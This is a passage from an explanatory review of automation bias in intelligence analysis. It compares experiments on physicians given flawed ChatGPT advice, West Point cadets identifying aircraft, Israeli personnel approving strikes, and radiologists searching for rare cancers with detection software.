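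Omission errors are different when an analyst opens only the images that software has flagged. The readers studied by Taib and colleagues still found 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but this analyst will find none of the launchers that the software missed, however alert she is. It would be odd to call this a bias if her office has told her to work that way. The radiology results still apply to how she treats the flags, but her omission rate depends on the software's sensitivity and on the office's decision about which images to open.

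Warning analysts face a similar problem when a system fails to raise an alert. A pilot can scan a fixed set of instruments with known normal ranges in a few seconds, even when no alarm has sounded. An analyst watching for an attack can quickly check an alert that points to a particular convoy or intercept, but without one she may not know which of a hundred feeds should have produced it. The cockpit experiments are therefore a better guide to false alarms than to missed ones, except in a warning centre that watches a small, fixed set of indicators.

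Pilots are also aboard the aircraft, so their own mistakes can hurt them. Analysts rarely face such direct consequences, which might make them less careful, although Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from making pilots more accountable.

### Judging a person or a company

Suppose software reports that a trading company is probably buying parts for a missile programme. The analyst can accept that, reject it or ask for more information. This looks like prescribing with computer advice because both involve a recommendation, a file to read and a short list of responses. The weak point in the comparison is that the analyst has no authoritative reference book for checking whether a company is a front, as the medical students had for dangerous combinations of drugs.

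The analyst can check the recommendation against records, but these may be the same records the software used. If a clerk entered the wrong owner in a company register, the software and the analyst will both find the wrong owner. An independent check would need evidence from another source, perhaps an informant or a request to another country, and that could take weeks.

Acting on the recommendation can also destroy the evidence about whether it was right. If the government blocks the shipment, nobody may learn what the parts were for. Dstl also says that in military intelligence, people rarely know what would have happened had they acted differently. This is one reason Dstl found formal experiments on AI and analysts less helpful than it had hoped. So the mechanism behind the prescribing results probably applies here too, and those results may understate the effect because checking the recommendation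 is so much harder here.

### Drafting with a language model

US intelligence agencies have written standards for analysis, which they adopted after the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, examined what a generative AI tool would need to do to meet two of the nine tradecraft standards. One requires analysts to separate the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments, and the other to consider alternatives.

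In his example, a surveillance team reports that an espionage suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A tool might summarise this as "evasive" driving, which is a judgment about the driver's purpose. To check that judgment, an analyst needs the tool to cite the report, separate the observations from its interpretation, and explain how it got from one to the other. If a later report establishes that someone else was driving, the tool also has to revise its conclusion.

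Checking even one adjective can take a lot of work, and citations help with only part of it. An analyst can use a citation to check whether a source supports a sentence, but not to find a hypothesis that the model left out. To find that, she has to think through the problem independently, which is the work the draft was supposed to save her.

Her ability to do this may also decline. For *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six experienced defence intelligence analysts about how they had handled a memorable task. The researchers conclude that analysts learn what is normal in their field partly by reading routine reports. If software extracted the names and places so that nobody had to read the reports, analysts would become worse at spotting what was unusual or missing. This is an inference from six interviews, and nobody measured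 a loss of skill. If it is right, a summarising tool's mistakes become harder to catch the longer an office uses it.

### Physicians given flawed advice from ChatGPT

The clinical experiment closest to this kind of work is the trial that Sánchez discusses, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025). Its participants were 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan who had been trained in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

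Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional medical resources and could also consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the answers. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps, so the score measured reasoning as well as the final answer.

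| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the second group's first choice was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. The effect on doctors who read the bad advice may have been larger, because about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and the rest could not have been misled by it. Making the tool optional did not prevent the harm, and an agency shouldn't assume that it would for analysts.

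Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites the trial as a clear demonstration of automation bias and extends the warning to psychologists, much as writers on intelligence extend it to analysts. But the trial, like the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, had no unaided group, so some of the 14 points could come from help that the second group didn't receive.

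Other studies help estimate how much of the gap was harm. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, an earlier trial with 50 physicians, those who had a language model did not reason significantly better than those with only conventional resources. If good advice helped the doctors in Pakistan equally little, most of the gap was harm. But their training may have helped them benefit more from good advice, a possibility that *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* raises in its survey of earlier work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes more direct evidence from a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy below the unaided baseline. At least part of the loss in the ChatGPT trial was therefore probably real harm.

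*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up study, made the advice easier to check. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three different language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others. This result would be expected if the effort of checking matters, since a traffic light takes little effort to read. But the physicians saw both cues together, so the benchmark figure, which served as a general warning about accuracy, may explain some of the difference.

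Explanations from the model are a less certain remedy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which seeing the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians notice and correct the model's errors. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The findings may differ because some readers can check an explanation against the original evidence. A radiologist can compare the explanation with the scan, but an analyst reading a summary of forty intercepts in a language she doesn't know can only judge whether the explanation sounds reasonable.

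Pfaff's concern about authoritative-sounding text applies here, but Sánchez found no study that had directly tested whether fluent prose makes automation bias more likely. There is better evidence about the effect of seeing a machine's output first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to a model when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. An analyst who begins with a machine's draft always works in that order.

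The ChatGPT trial differs from intelligence drafting in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. The doctors had about twelve minutes for a case whose facts were already written out, while an analyst may have a week and can ask for new collection, which should help her catch errors. But the doctors wrote their own answers and could ignore the advice without extra work. When a model writes the draft, its claims stay in the report unless somebody removes them.

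## What happens when soldiers and intelligence personnel are tested directly?

In the few experiments with military participants, people deferred to AI less than in the clinical experiments. West Point cadets seldom abandoned a right answer for wrong AI advice, and Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike based on intelligence from a machine than from a human officer. But the cadets were sorting aircraft into two classes and the Israelis were deciding whether to attack, so neither group was doing an analyst's job. Neither experiment tested omission errors, which rose more consistently than commission errors in the cockpit and clinical experiments.

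### Friend or enemy

The West Point experiment repeats one reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which had 9,000 adult participants in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. Then they identified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some of the features obscured.

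In eight of the nine conditions, participants gave a first answer, received a recommendation, and could then keep their answer or change it. In the ninth, they received no recommendation and their first answer stood. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right.

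Participants changed their answer in 23% of the trials with advice. They were more likely to change it if they had done badly on the practice aircraft. With AI advice, people who got none of these right switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people who got all five right.

Horowitz and Kahn focused on how much people already knew about AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index, and estimated that the chance of someone switching their answer after AI advice rose from 20% at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the top. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

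Despite the title, the curve shows how often people switched, and some of those switches were from a wrong answer to a right one. It therefore has the same weakness as any overall follow rate. Horowitz and Kahn do report one result on accuracy. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with the least AI background improved their answer in about half of the switches they made on AI advice, and those with the most did so in nearly 70%. Knowing about AI may therefore help people choose which advice to take. But few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about it correctly.

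### Two error rates for the same cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets, who will become US Army officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The researchers saw reasons to expect either result. Officers who feel pressure to act fast and lack technical training might rely on a machine more than civilians do. But West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they expect to use such systems in combat, so they have a strong reason to learn where the systems fail.

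Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from what they saw. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. A regression in the same paper gives error rates about twice as high, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, but the cadets' rate is still less than half the public's.

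The difference comes from the denominators. The 3.9% is 20 errors in 516 trials. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked for trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but there should have been only about half that many such trials. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 trials with advice. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in about 262 of them. The 516 therefore seems to include every easy trial with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,560 trials, close to the 1,592 the paper reports.

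The regression covers only trials in which the advice was wrong. If the advice was wrong in half of the 516 trials, the cadets made 20 errors in about 258 trials, or 7.8%, close to the regression's 8.3%.

Even this denominator is too large under the stricter definition of over-reliance, which counts only people who had the right answer and gave it up. During practice, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%. Applying those rates to the easy rounds gives the last row of this table.

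| Share of trials in which participants switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Out of all easy trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Out of those in which the advice was wrong | about 8% | about 18% |
| Out of those in which the advice was wrong and the first answer was right (estimate) | about 10% | about 35% |

The estimate for the public is uncertain. It would be about 28% if practice had raised their accuracy to 65% by the time the real rounds began.

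The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But the study counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft as friendly, and then received the same answer from the AI, had no reason to change hers, yet she seems to have been counted as rejecting the advice.

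The number of rejections supports this reading. There were 229 among the cadets, out of about 258 trials with correct advice. If all of these were real refusals, the cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. But if 77% of their first answers were right, they already agreed with the advice in about 199 of those trials. In the other 59 or so, they accepted the correction 29 times. On that estimate, they refused about half of the good corrections and accepted about a tenth of the bad ones. This is an inference from the published counts, not a result in the paper, though Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

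### Why the cadets made fewer errors

Members of the public scored 52% during practice, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers. They did this poorly even with unlimited time and the right answer shown after each aircraft, so some may not have understood the task or tried very hard. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a teammate trained for the job. A high rate of following wrong advice is weak evidence of bias when people are guessing, as it is when doctors defer to software on hard cases.

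The gap between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, so skill may not be the whole explanation, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The regression also gives little support to Kahn and colleagues' preferred explanation, that military education and exposure to AI taught the cadets to use it well. If knowing about AI protected people, those who knew more should have made fewer errors, and the regression found no significant sign of that. However, it tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier experiment. The cadets also made only about 20 errors, which limits what the regression could detect, and the 95% confidence interval for their error rate runs from 4.4% to 12.1%.

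The two groups also differed in other ways. The public sample came from nine countries and took part in 2022. The cadets took part in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar, and earned a small amount of course credit. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because the aircraft were the same. That holds for the task, but people's attitudes to an AI adviser may have changed. The researchers accept that they cannot prove training made the difference.

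The cadets did respond to a cue that made no difference to the public. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. (The paper's summary statistics put overall switching about twice as high, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, so the contrast between the two descriptions is safer to use than the percentages themselves.)

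Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration. That would be true in an agency with sound testing, where a well-tested tool should be more accurate. In the experiment, however, the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions. The cadets were relying on a label, and would probably have relied on a misleading one just as readily. An analyst could make the same mistake with software that her agency had "validated" on images of a different region.

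The cadets switched about as often with AI advice (6.5% of trials) as with human advice (6.1%). The source of the advice also made little difference to the physicians in the experiment that Sánchez describes.

### Approving a strike

Israeli military personnel did distinguish between intelligence from an AI and intelligence from human analysts. For *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets. They planned to have military personnel assess intelligence about targets from one of the two sources and to see which source they deferred to more, according to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military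 Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 participants in all.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports no evidence of automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when the strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky argues that the claim that commanders will approve AI targets without scrutiny risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence, because legal and ethical scholars have repeated it so often. He also warns that his result comes from a single study with clear limitations.

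The experiment is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will defer to a machine because it seems more objective than a person. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would notice that the machine was wrong, because it compared approval of AI recommendations with approval of human ones. Measuring over-reliance requires comparing approval with the accuracy of the recommendations.

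Suppose officers approve 70 of 100 targets when human analysts recommend them, and only 60 of the same 100 when an AI does. The officers are more averse to the AI, but if only 40 of the 100 are genuine military targets, they have still approved at least 20 false ones that it recommended. To detect this, an experimenter would have to know which targets were false, as Kahn and colleagues did with their aircraft.

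Approving a strike also requires an officer to weigh the risk to civilians. She may be certain that a building is an enemy headquarters and still refuse to bomb it because families live next door. If she wants stronger evidence before risking those lives, and thinks a human source provides it, she may turn down the AI's target without believing that the AI is wrong. An imagery analyst deciding whether a vehicle is a launcher may not know who lives nearby. A high risk to civilians could therefore make the officer more cautious without making the analyst more careful, and the officer may never see the image that the analyst misread.

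Distrust of a machine can also lead people to attack. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification and substituted a wrong judgment. The machine's output was a reason not to fire, whereas in the Israeli experiments the machine recommended attacking, so aversion to it meant fewer strikes.

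When the Israeli researchers gave participants more detailed information, the preference for human sources disappeared, according to Shereshevsky. The abstract makes the weaker claim that explanatory features reduced the aversion to AI and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Perhaps participants were willing to take a human officer's word for a target but wanted to see a machine's reasons. The extra detail brought approval rates for targets proposed by AI and by human officers closer together, which is an improvement if the AI's targets are sound. But comparing approval rates can't show whether the detail also helped people reject unsound ones.

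Some accounts of actual operations describe deference to AI rather than aversion. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an Opinio Juris post, tries to reconcile conflicting reports about the Israeli military's use of AI in Gaza. It recounts allegations by newspapers' intelligence sources that analysts were a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that recommends people as targets, and spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think the early accounts of decisions within seconds are probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders would accept under the rules of engagement.

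The 20-second claim, if true, could still be compatible with the experimental result. Someone who is wary of a machine in a survey may have little chance to act on that wariness when dozens of recommendations are waiting. Shereshevsky illustrates the difference in volume with a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI that generates 50 a day. The approvals might also reflect orders more than personal judgment. Kahn and colleagues point out that if commanders write procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the commanders are at fault, and the individual operator need not be biased.

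The Australian Army Research Centre raises the further possibility that people sometimes ignore the aid. Its project put participants through realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and recorded what they did. The results suggest that researchers should not assume people always give the system's data some weight. Someone who ignores a tool will not be misled by it, but she might look like a careful sceptic in an experiment that only counts how often people follow the advice.

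### Reading reports and talking to analysts

All-source analysis involves a lot of reading, which the aircraft and strike experiments did not test. Nitzl and colleagues (2025) came closer in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence*, where participants analysed texts under time pressure, some with AI functions and others without.

Participants who had the AI produced better assessments. The advantage might be smaller for an analyst with a whole day, because help with reading is most useful to people who are short of time.

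The AI was less useful when sources were ambiguous or contradicted each other, as they often are in intelligence work. After the 2017 chemical attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, for example, the Syrian and Russian governments disputed Western governments' account. An analyst has to decide which version to believe, and a summary that blends them may hide the disagreement. But Nitzl and colleagues designed their experiment to measure how much the AI functions helped, so it does not show how often people accept a wrong summary. People can do better overall with a tool and still accept most of its errors, as the flight simulator students did.

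For *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022), Stephen Dorton and Samantha Harper asked intelligence professionals about incidents in which they had gained or lost trust in an AI tool. The most common factors were the tool's performance and how well people could understand its output, and most incidents involved more than one factor. Trust also depended on other people, such as the tool's developers and those who used its output.

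These interviews cover what people learn about a system from its developers and from colleagues, which the experiments leave out. The cadets knew their adviser only from a sentence on a screen. A working analyst may know who built her software, have complained to them about it, and have heard from a colleague that it fails in snow. That could make her reliance on it better calibrated than a cadet's, or worse if the developers have since fixed the fault her colleague described.

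Interviews cannot show which is more common. They record how much analysts trust automation rather than how much they rely on it, and they depend on memories that may be as faulty as those of the pilots in the engine fire experiment. Analysts can describe only the incidents they know about, so the interviews are likely to miss errors that nobody discovered.

### Do the military results contradict the medical ones?

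The cadets' results look very different from those of the radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues, but the cadets had to answer before seeing the advice, whereas the radiologists saw the suggested category while reading the mammogram. The closest clinical comparison is Goddard's experiment, in which general practitioners also decided before seeing the advice. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they abandoned that answer in an estimated 34% of cases. The matching estimates above are 28% to 35% for the public and about 10% for the cadets, so only the cadets differed much from the general practitioners.

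The cadets' task was also easier than prescribing. They had three features to check and two possible answers, and in the rounds that Kahn and colleagues analysed, the visible features were enough to determine the correct answer. If people follow wrong advice more when checking is laborious, as Lyell and Coiera suggest, cadets should do better than doctors on such a task even if they are no better at judging a machine's advice. An analyst comparing a clear image of a ship with a reference photograph may do as well as the cadets did, but their 10% is no guide to how an analyst would do when assessing whether a trading company is a front, which is much harder to check.

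The experiment was also too short for complacency to develop, whereas an analyst may use the same software for years. The whole survey took a median of 12 minutes, while the volunteers in the simulator experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh became complacent after about 20 minutes.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test omission errors, because participants always judged the aircraft themselves before receiving any advice. The strike experiments began with a target that a person or system had already proposed, so they also could not show what happens when software leaves a launcher unmarked. The best available evidence on that still comes from the mammogram readers who missed more cancers when the AI had marked nothing, though they were not military personnel.

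The choice of participants also limits the findings. The cadets were about 22 years old and had not yet served as officers, and the researchers call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers. More experienced people might be harder to mislead, but experience protected radiologists in some experiments and not in others. A working imagery analyst's institution and training are more like the cadets', but her daily work is more like a radiologist's. If her software draws boxes on the image before she has looked at it, the mammography experiments are the better guide to the errors she is likely to make.

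## How does the rarity of targets and of machine errors change reliance?

The mammography experiments differ from an imagery analyst's job in how often targets appear and how often the machine is wrong. Two-thirds of the mammograms that Taib and colleagues used contained a cancer, whereas an analyst may go weeks without seeing a launcher. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their test suggestions wrong, which Sánchez says is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Both rates affect how people treat a decision aid, and an agency that knows one may still know very little about the other.

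### What a flag is worth when targets are rare

Suppose software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% searches 10,000 images. Only the number of images that contain a target changes between the columns of this table.

| | Enriched reader study | Cancer screening | Rare military target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target prevalence | 40% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Images with a target | 4,000 | 50 | 1 |
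| Real targets flagged | 3,600 | 45 | 0.9 |
| False flags | 300 | about 500 | about 500 |
| Share of flags that are real (positive predictive value) | 92% | 8% | 0.2% |
| Unflagged images that contain a target | 1 in 15 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 95,000 |
| Machine error rate | 7% | 5% | 5% |

As targets become rarer, the software's error rate barely changes, but the chance that a flag is correct falls by a factor of about 500. A supplier could truthfully describe the software as "95% accurate" to both a hospital and an intelligence agency, yet the agency's analysts would find that nearly every flag was false. Software that never flagged anything would be useless, but its error rate in the last column would be even lower, at 0.01%.

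Someone who works with this software will learn different habits in different settings. A radiologist in the enriched study who accepts every flag is right 12 times out of 13. An analyst looking for the rare target has to open about 560 flagged images to find one launcher, which takes about 28 working days at 20 flags a day. She will probably come to expect that flags are false. She will also find that unflagged images are almost always empty, and may stop looking at them. Both habits make her more likely to miss the launcher. It would be misleading to call her either trusting or distrustful, because she trusts the software only when it doesn't flag an image.

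The analyst is right that any given flag is probably false, and this belief does no harm as long as she keeps opening them. A flagged image is still 18 times as likely to contain a launcher as one picked at random, so it is worth the half minute it takes to inspect. She can inspect all 500 in about four hours.

Sánchez describes an independent check of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals were using to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospitalizations, the model caught a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Its reported sensitivity and specificity imply that about 7% of the hospitalizations involved sepsis. If 40% had, 56% of the alerts would have been correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

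The problem gets worse when people run a detector on material collected for other purposes. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, a 2026 review, warns about "opportunistic imaging", in which AI looks for signs of disease in scans taken for any reason. Most of the people scanned are at low risk, so many of the findings will be false. An agency that runs a launcher detector on its whole archive of satellite images would be doing much the same thing.

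### Why people miss rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, with or without software. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It became known through an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, in which volunteers looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and up to 30% when only 1% did.

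Two changes in behaviour seem to explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People demand more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up sooner on displays where they have found nothing. Eye-tracking evidence suggests that giving up early matters a great deal, since most misses occurred when people stopped before they had looked at the target. Both changes are understandable, because someone who answers "nothing there" after a quick look is right 99% of the time when only 1% of displays contain a target.

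*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) offered a less worrying explanation. People who press the "absent" key hundreds of times in a row may press it when a target is present and realise their mistake a moment later. People missed far fewer targets when they could correct their last answer. But later experiments found that such slips explain only part of the effect. In one experiment from *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017), corrections cut misses of rare cancers from 18.5% to 10.2%, compared with 0.7% when cancers were common. An analyst can usually reopen an image, so the corrected figures are the better guide to her work.

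These volunteers had no medical training. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, too small a rise for anyone to notice. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

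The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six readers in the laboratory found 7 of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed, so those cancers were visible to someone who expected to find them. The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% compared with 27%), although this difference was not statistically significant. Fewer false alarms would be consistent with the radiologists demanding more evidence in the clinic.

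The clinic differed from the laboratory in more than prevalence, so factors such as interruptions and fatigue might explain some of the misses. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed a real patient's health was at stake. They add that an experiment varying only prevalence would be impractical. Staff in a working clinic would notice at once if half the mammograms showed cancer, and a realistic prevalence in the laboratory would require thousands of healthy cases.

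Some medical studies have found no effect of prevalence, possibly because of how they measured performance. One widely cited experiment used the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a reader can tell diseased cases from healthy ones across all possible thresholds. A reader who becomes more reluctant to report disease will miss more of it and raise fewer false alarms, but her area under the curve can stay the same. When the researchers later reanalysed their data, they found that readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence. That shift matters to an intelligence agency even if its analysts' eyesight and skill are unaffected, because an overly cautious analyst can leave a real launcher unreported.

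One type of target can also be rare even when targets as a whole are fairly common. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An imagery analyst who sees military trucks every day could likewise be prone to missing a launcher that she has seen twice in her career. The players were not professionals and risked nothing by missing a bomb, so the 27% figure does not predict how often she would find the launcher.

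### How software affects the search for rare targets

A decision aid ought to help most when people are inclined to give up early. Kunar and colleagues tested this by adding red boxes, supposedly from detection software, to their mammograms. Each of 24 volunteers searched 200 images, half of which contained a cancer, and 5,000 images, 2% of which did. The boxes marked 60% of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong spot for another 20%, and were absent for the other 20%. The figures for searching without boxes come from a separate group of 24.

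| Share of cancers missed | Cancer in 50% of images | Cancer in 2% of images |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Software boxed the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Software boxed the wrong spot | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| Software drew no box | 1.7% | 25.8% |

Volunteers were more likely to miss an unmarked cancer with the software than without it, by only one percentage point when cancers were common but by nearly 16 points when they were rare. Weighted by how often each of the three kinds of cancer occurred, the overall miss rate when cancers were rare was about 11.5% with the software, slightly higher than without it. The harm on cancers the software failed to mark offset its help with those it marked.

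Volunteers may have missed more cancers because so few of the unmarked images contained one. The software marked most of the cancers, so in the 2% condition only about 1 in 190 unmarked images (0.5%) contained a cancer, compared with 1 in 5 in the 50% condition. Volunteers spent 0.67 seconds on an unmarked image without a cancer when cancers were rare and 0.87 seconds when they were common. The volunteers with software also had five times as many low-prevalence images to search as the other group, so boredom may account for some of the extra misses.

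False boxes did much less harm than missing ones. Only about 5% of the boxes in the 2% condition contained a cancer, but volunteers reported a cancer in just 2.8% of the healthy images with a box. This fits the cockpit and clinical experiments, where missing flags did more consistent harm than false ones.

The result changed when volunteers had more kinds of target to look for. In the first experiments, they looked for one cancer they had memorised. In later ones, they looked for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign, which is closer to what an imagery analyst does. Without software, they missed 8.5% of the cancers when masses were common and 20% when masses were rare. With software, rarity made no significant difference to how many they missed, and by the same weighting they missed about 10% of the cancers when masses were rare.

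The volunteers with software also raised more false alarms. When masses were rare, they reported one in 47% of the empty images where the software had drawn a box and 32% of those where it had not, compared with 13% for the group without software. The software seems to have made them more willing to report a mass, even where it marked nothing. An imagery office could not work that way, because if analysts reported launchers in a third of their empty images, a real one would be lost among the false reports. These experiments therefore don't show whether software reduces or increases misses of rare targets overall. In all of them, though, people missed many more of the targets the software failed to mark than of those it marked correctly.

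The problem remained when Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the boxes with a line of text beside the mammogram. Their 152 students each searched 300 images, 10% of which contained a cancer. The software was right about two-thirds of the images, but only 20 of its 110 warnings were correct because so few images contained a cancer. The students raised more false alarms when they saw a warning and, on average, missed more cancers when they did not.

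Students missed more cancers overall when the software labelled every image, including those it classified as healthy, than when it labelled only suspicious ones. A message such as "Cancer Absent" may be more reassuring than no message. An analyst might likewise search an image less carefully under a banner reading "no launcher detected" than with no banner. But one of the four experiments contradicted the general pattern. When the software displayed "Cancer Likely" on suspicious images and nothing on the others, students missed more of the cancers it had flagged, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why.

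### What happens when half the cases contain a target

A Swedish experiment shows how much readers' behaviour can change when a test set contains many cancers. Three breast radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. The researchers did not tell the radiologists the proportion. Two radiologists read each mammogram and discussed it if either had flagged it.

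| | Cancers recalled | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Experiment without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Experiment with AI, six weeks later | 75% | 86% |

The researchers think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common in the set and became more willing to recall women. The original readers were different people who had each woman's biopsy history and symptoms, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference. The laboratory results would still be a very poor guide to ordinary screening. Among 10,000 women of whom 50 had cancer, readers who performed as the radiologists did without AI in the experiment would find about 41 cancers and recall about 3,300 healthy women. At the original readers' rates, they would find about 31 cancers and recall about 200 healthy women.

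With the AI, the readers then moved part of the way back. Its scores ran from 0 to 100, and the researchers had set the threshold for a positive reading to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. The readers missed 39 cancers with the AI that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. They also recalled far fewer healthy women.

Whether this shift is a harmful bias depends on the prevalence of cancer. In a set where half the women have cancer, readers who move towards the AI's stricter threshold miss cancers they could have caught. In ordinary screening, the same shift might correct a reader's excess caution. The Swedish researchers distinguish it from the more familiar problem of accepting a wrong answer on a particular case, which is harmful at any prevalence.

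In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, some of the sensitivity that readers lost on the cancers the AI missed could reflect a shift towards the AI's threshold that occurred only because the set contained so much cancer. The readers' unaided score may also have been unusually good for the same reason. But Kunar and colleagues found that an unmarked cancer was more likely to be missed when cancers were rare, so the harm in a real clinic could be smaller or larger than the 32 points in the experiment.

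### When the machine is rarely wrong

The machine error rate requires a separate calculation:

uncaught errors = machine error rate × chance that a person follows an error

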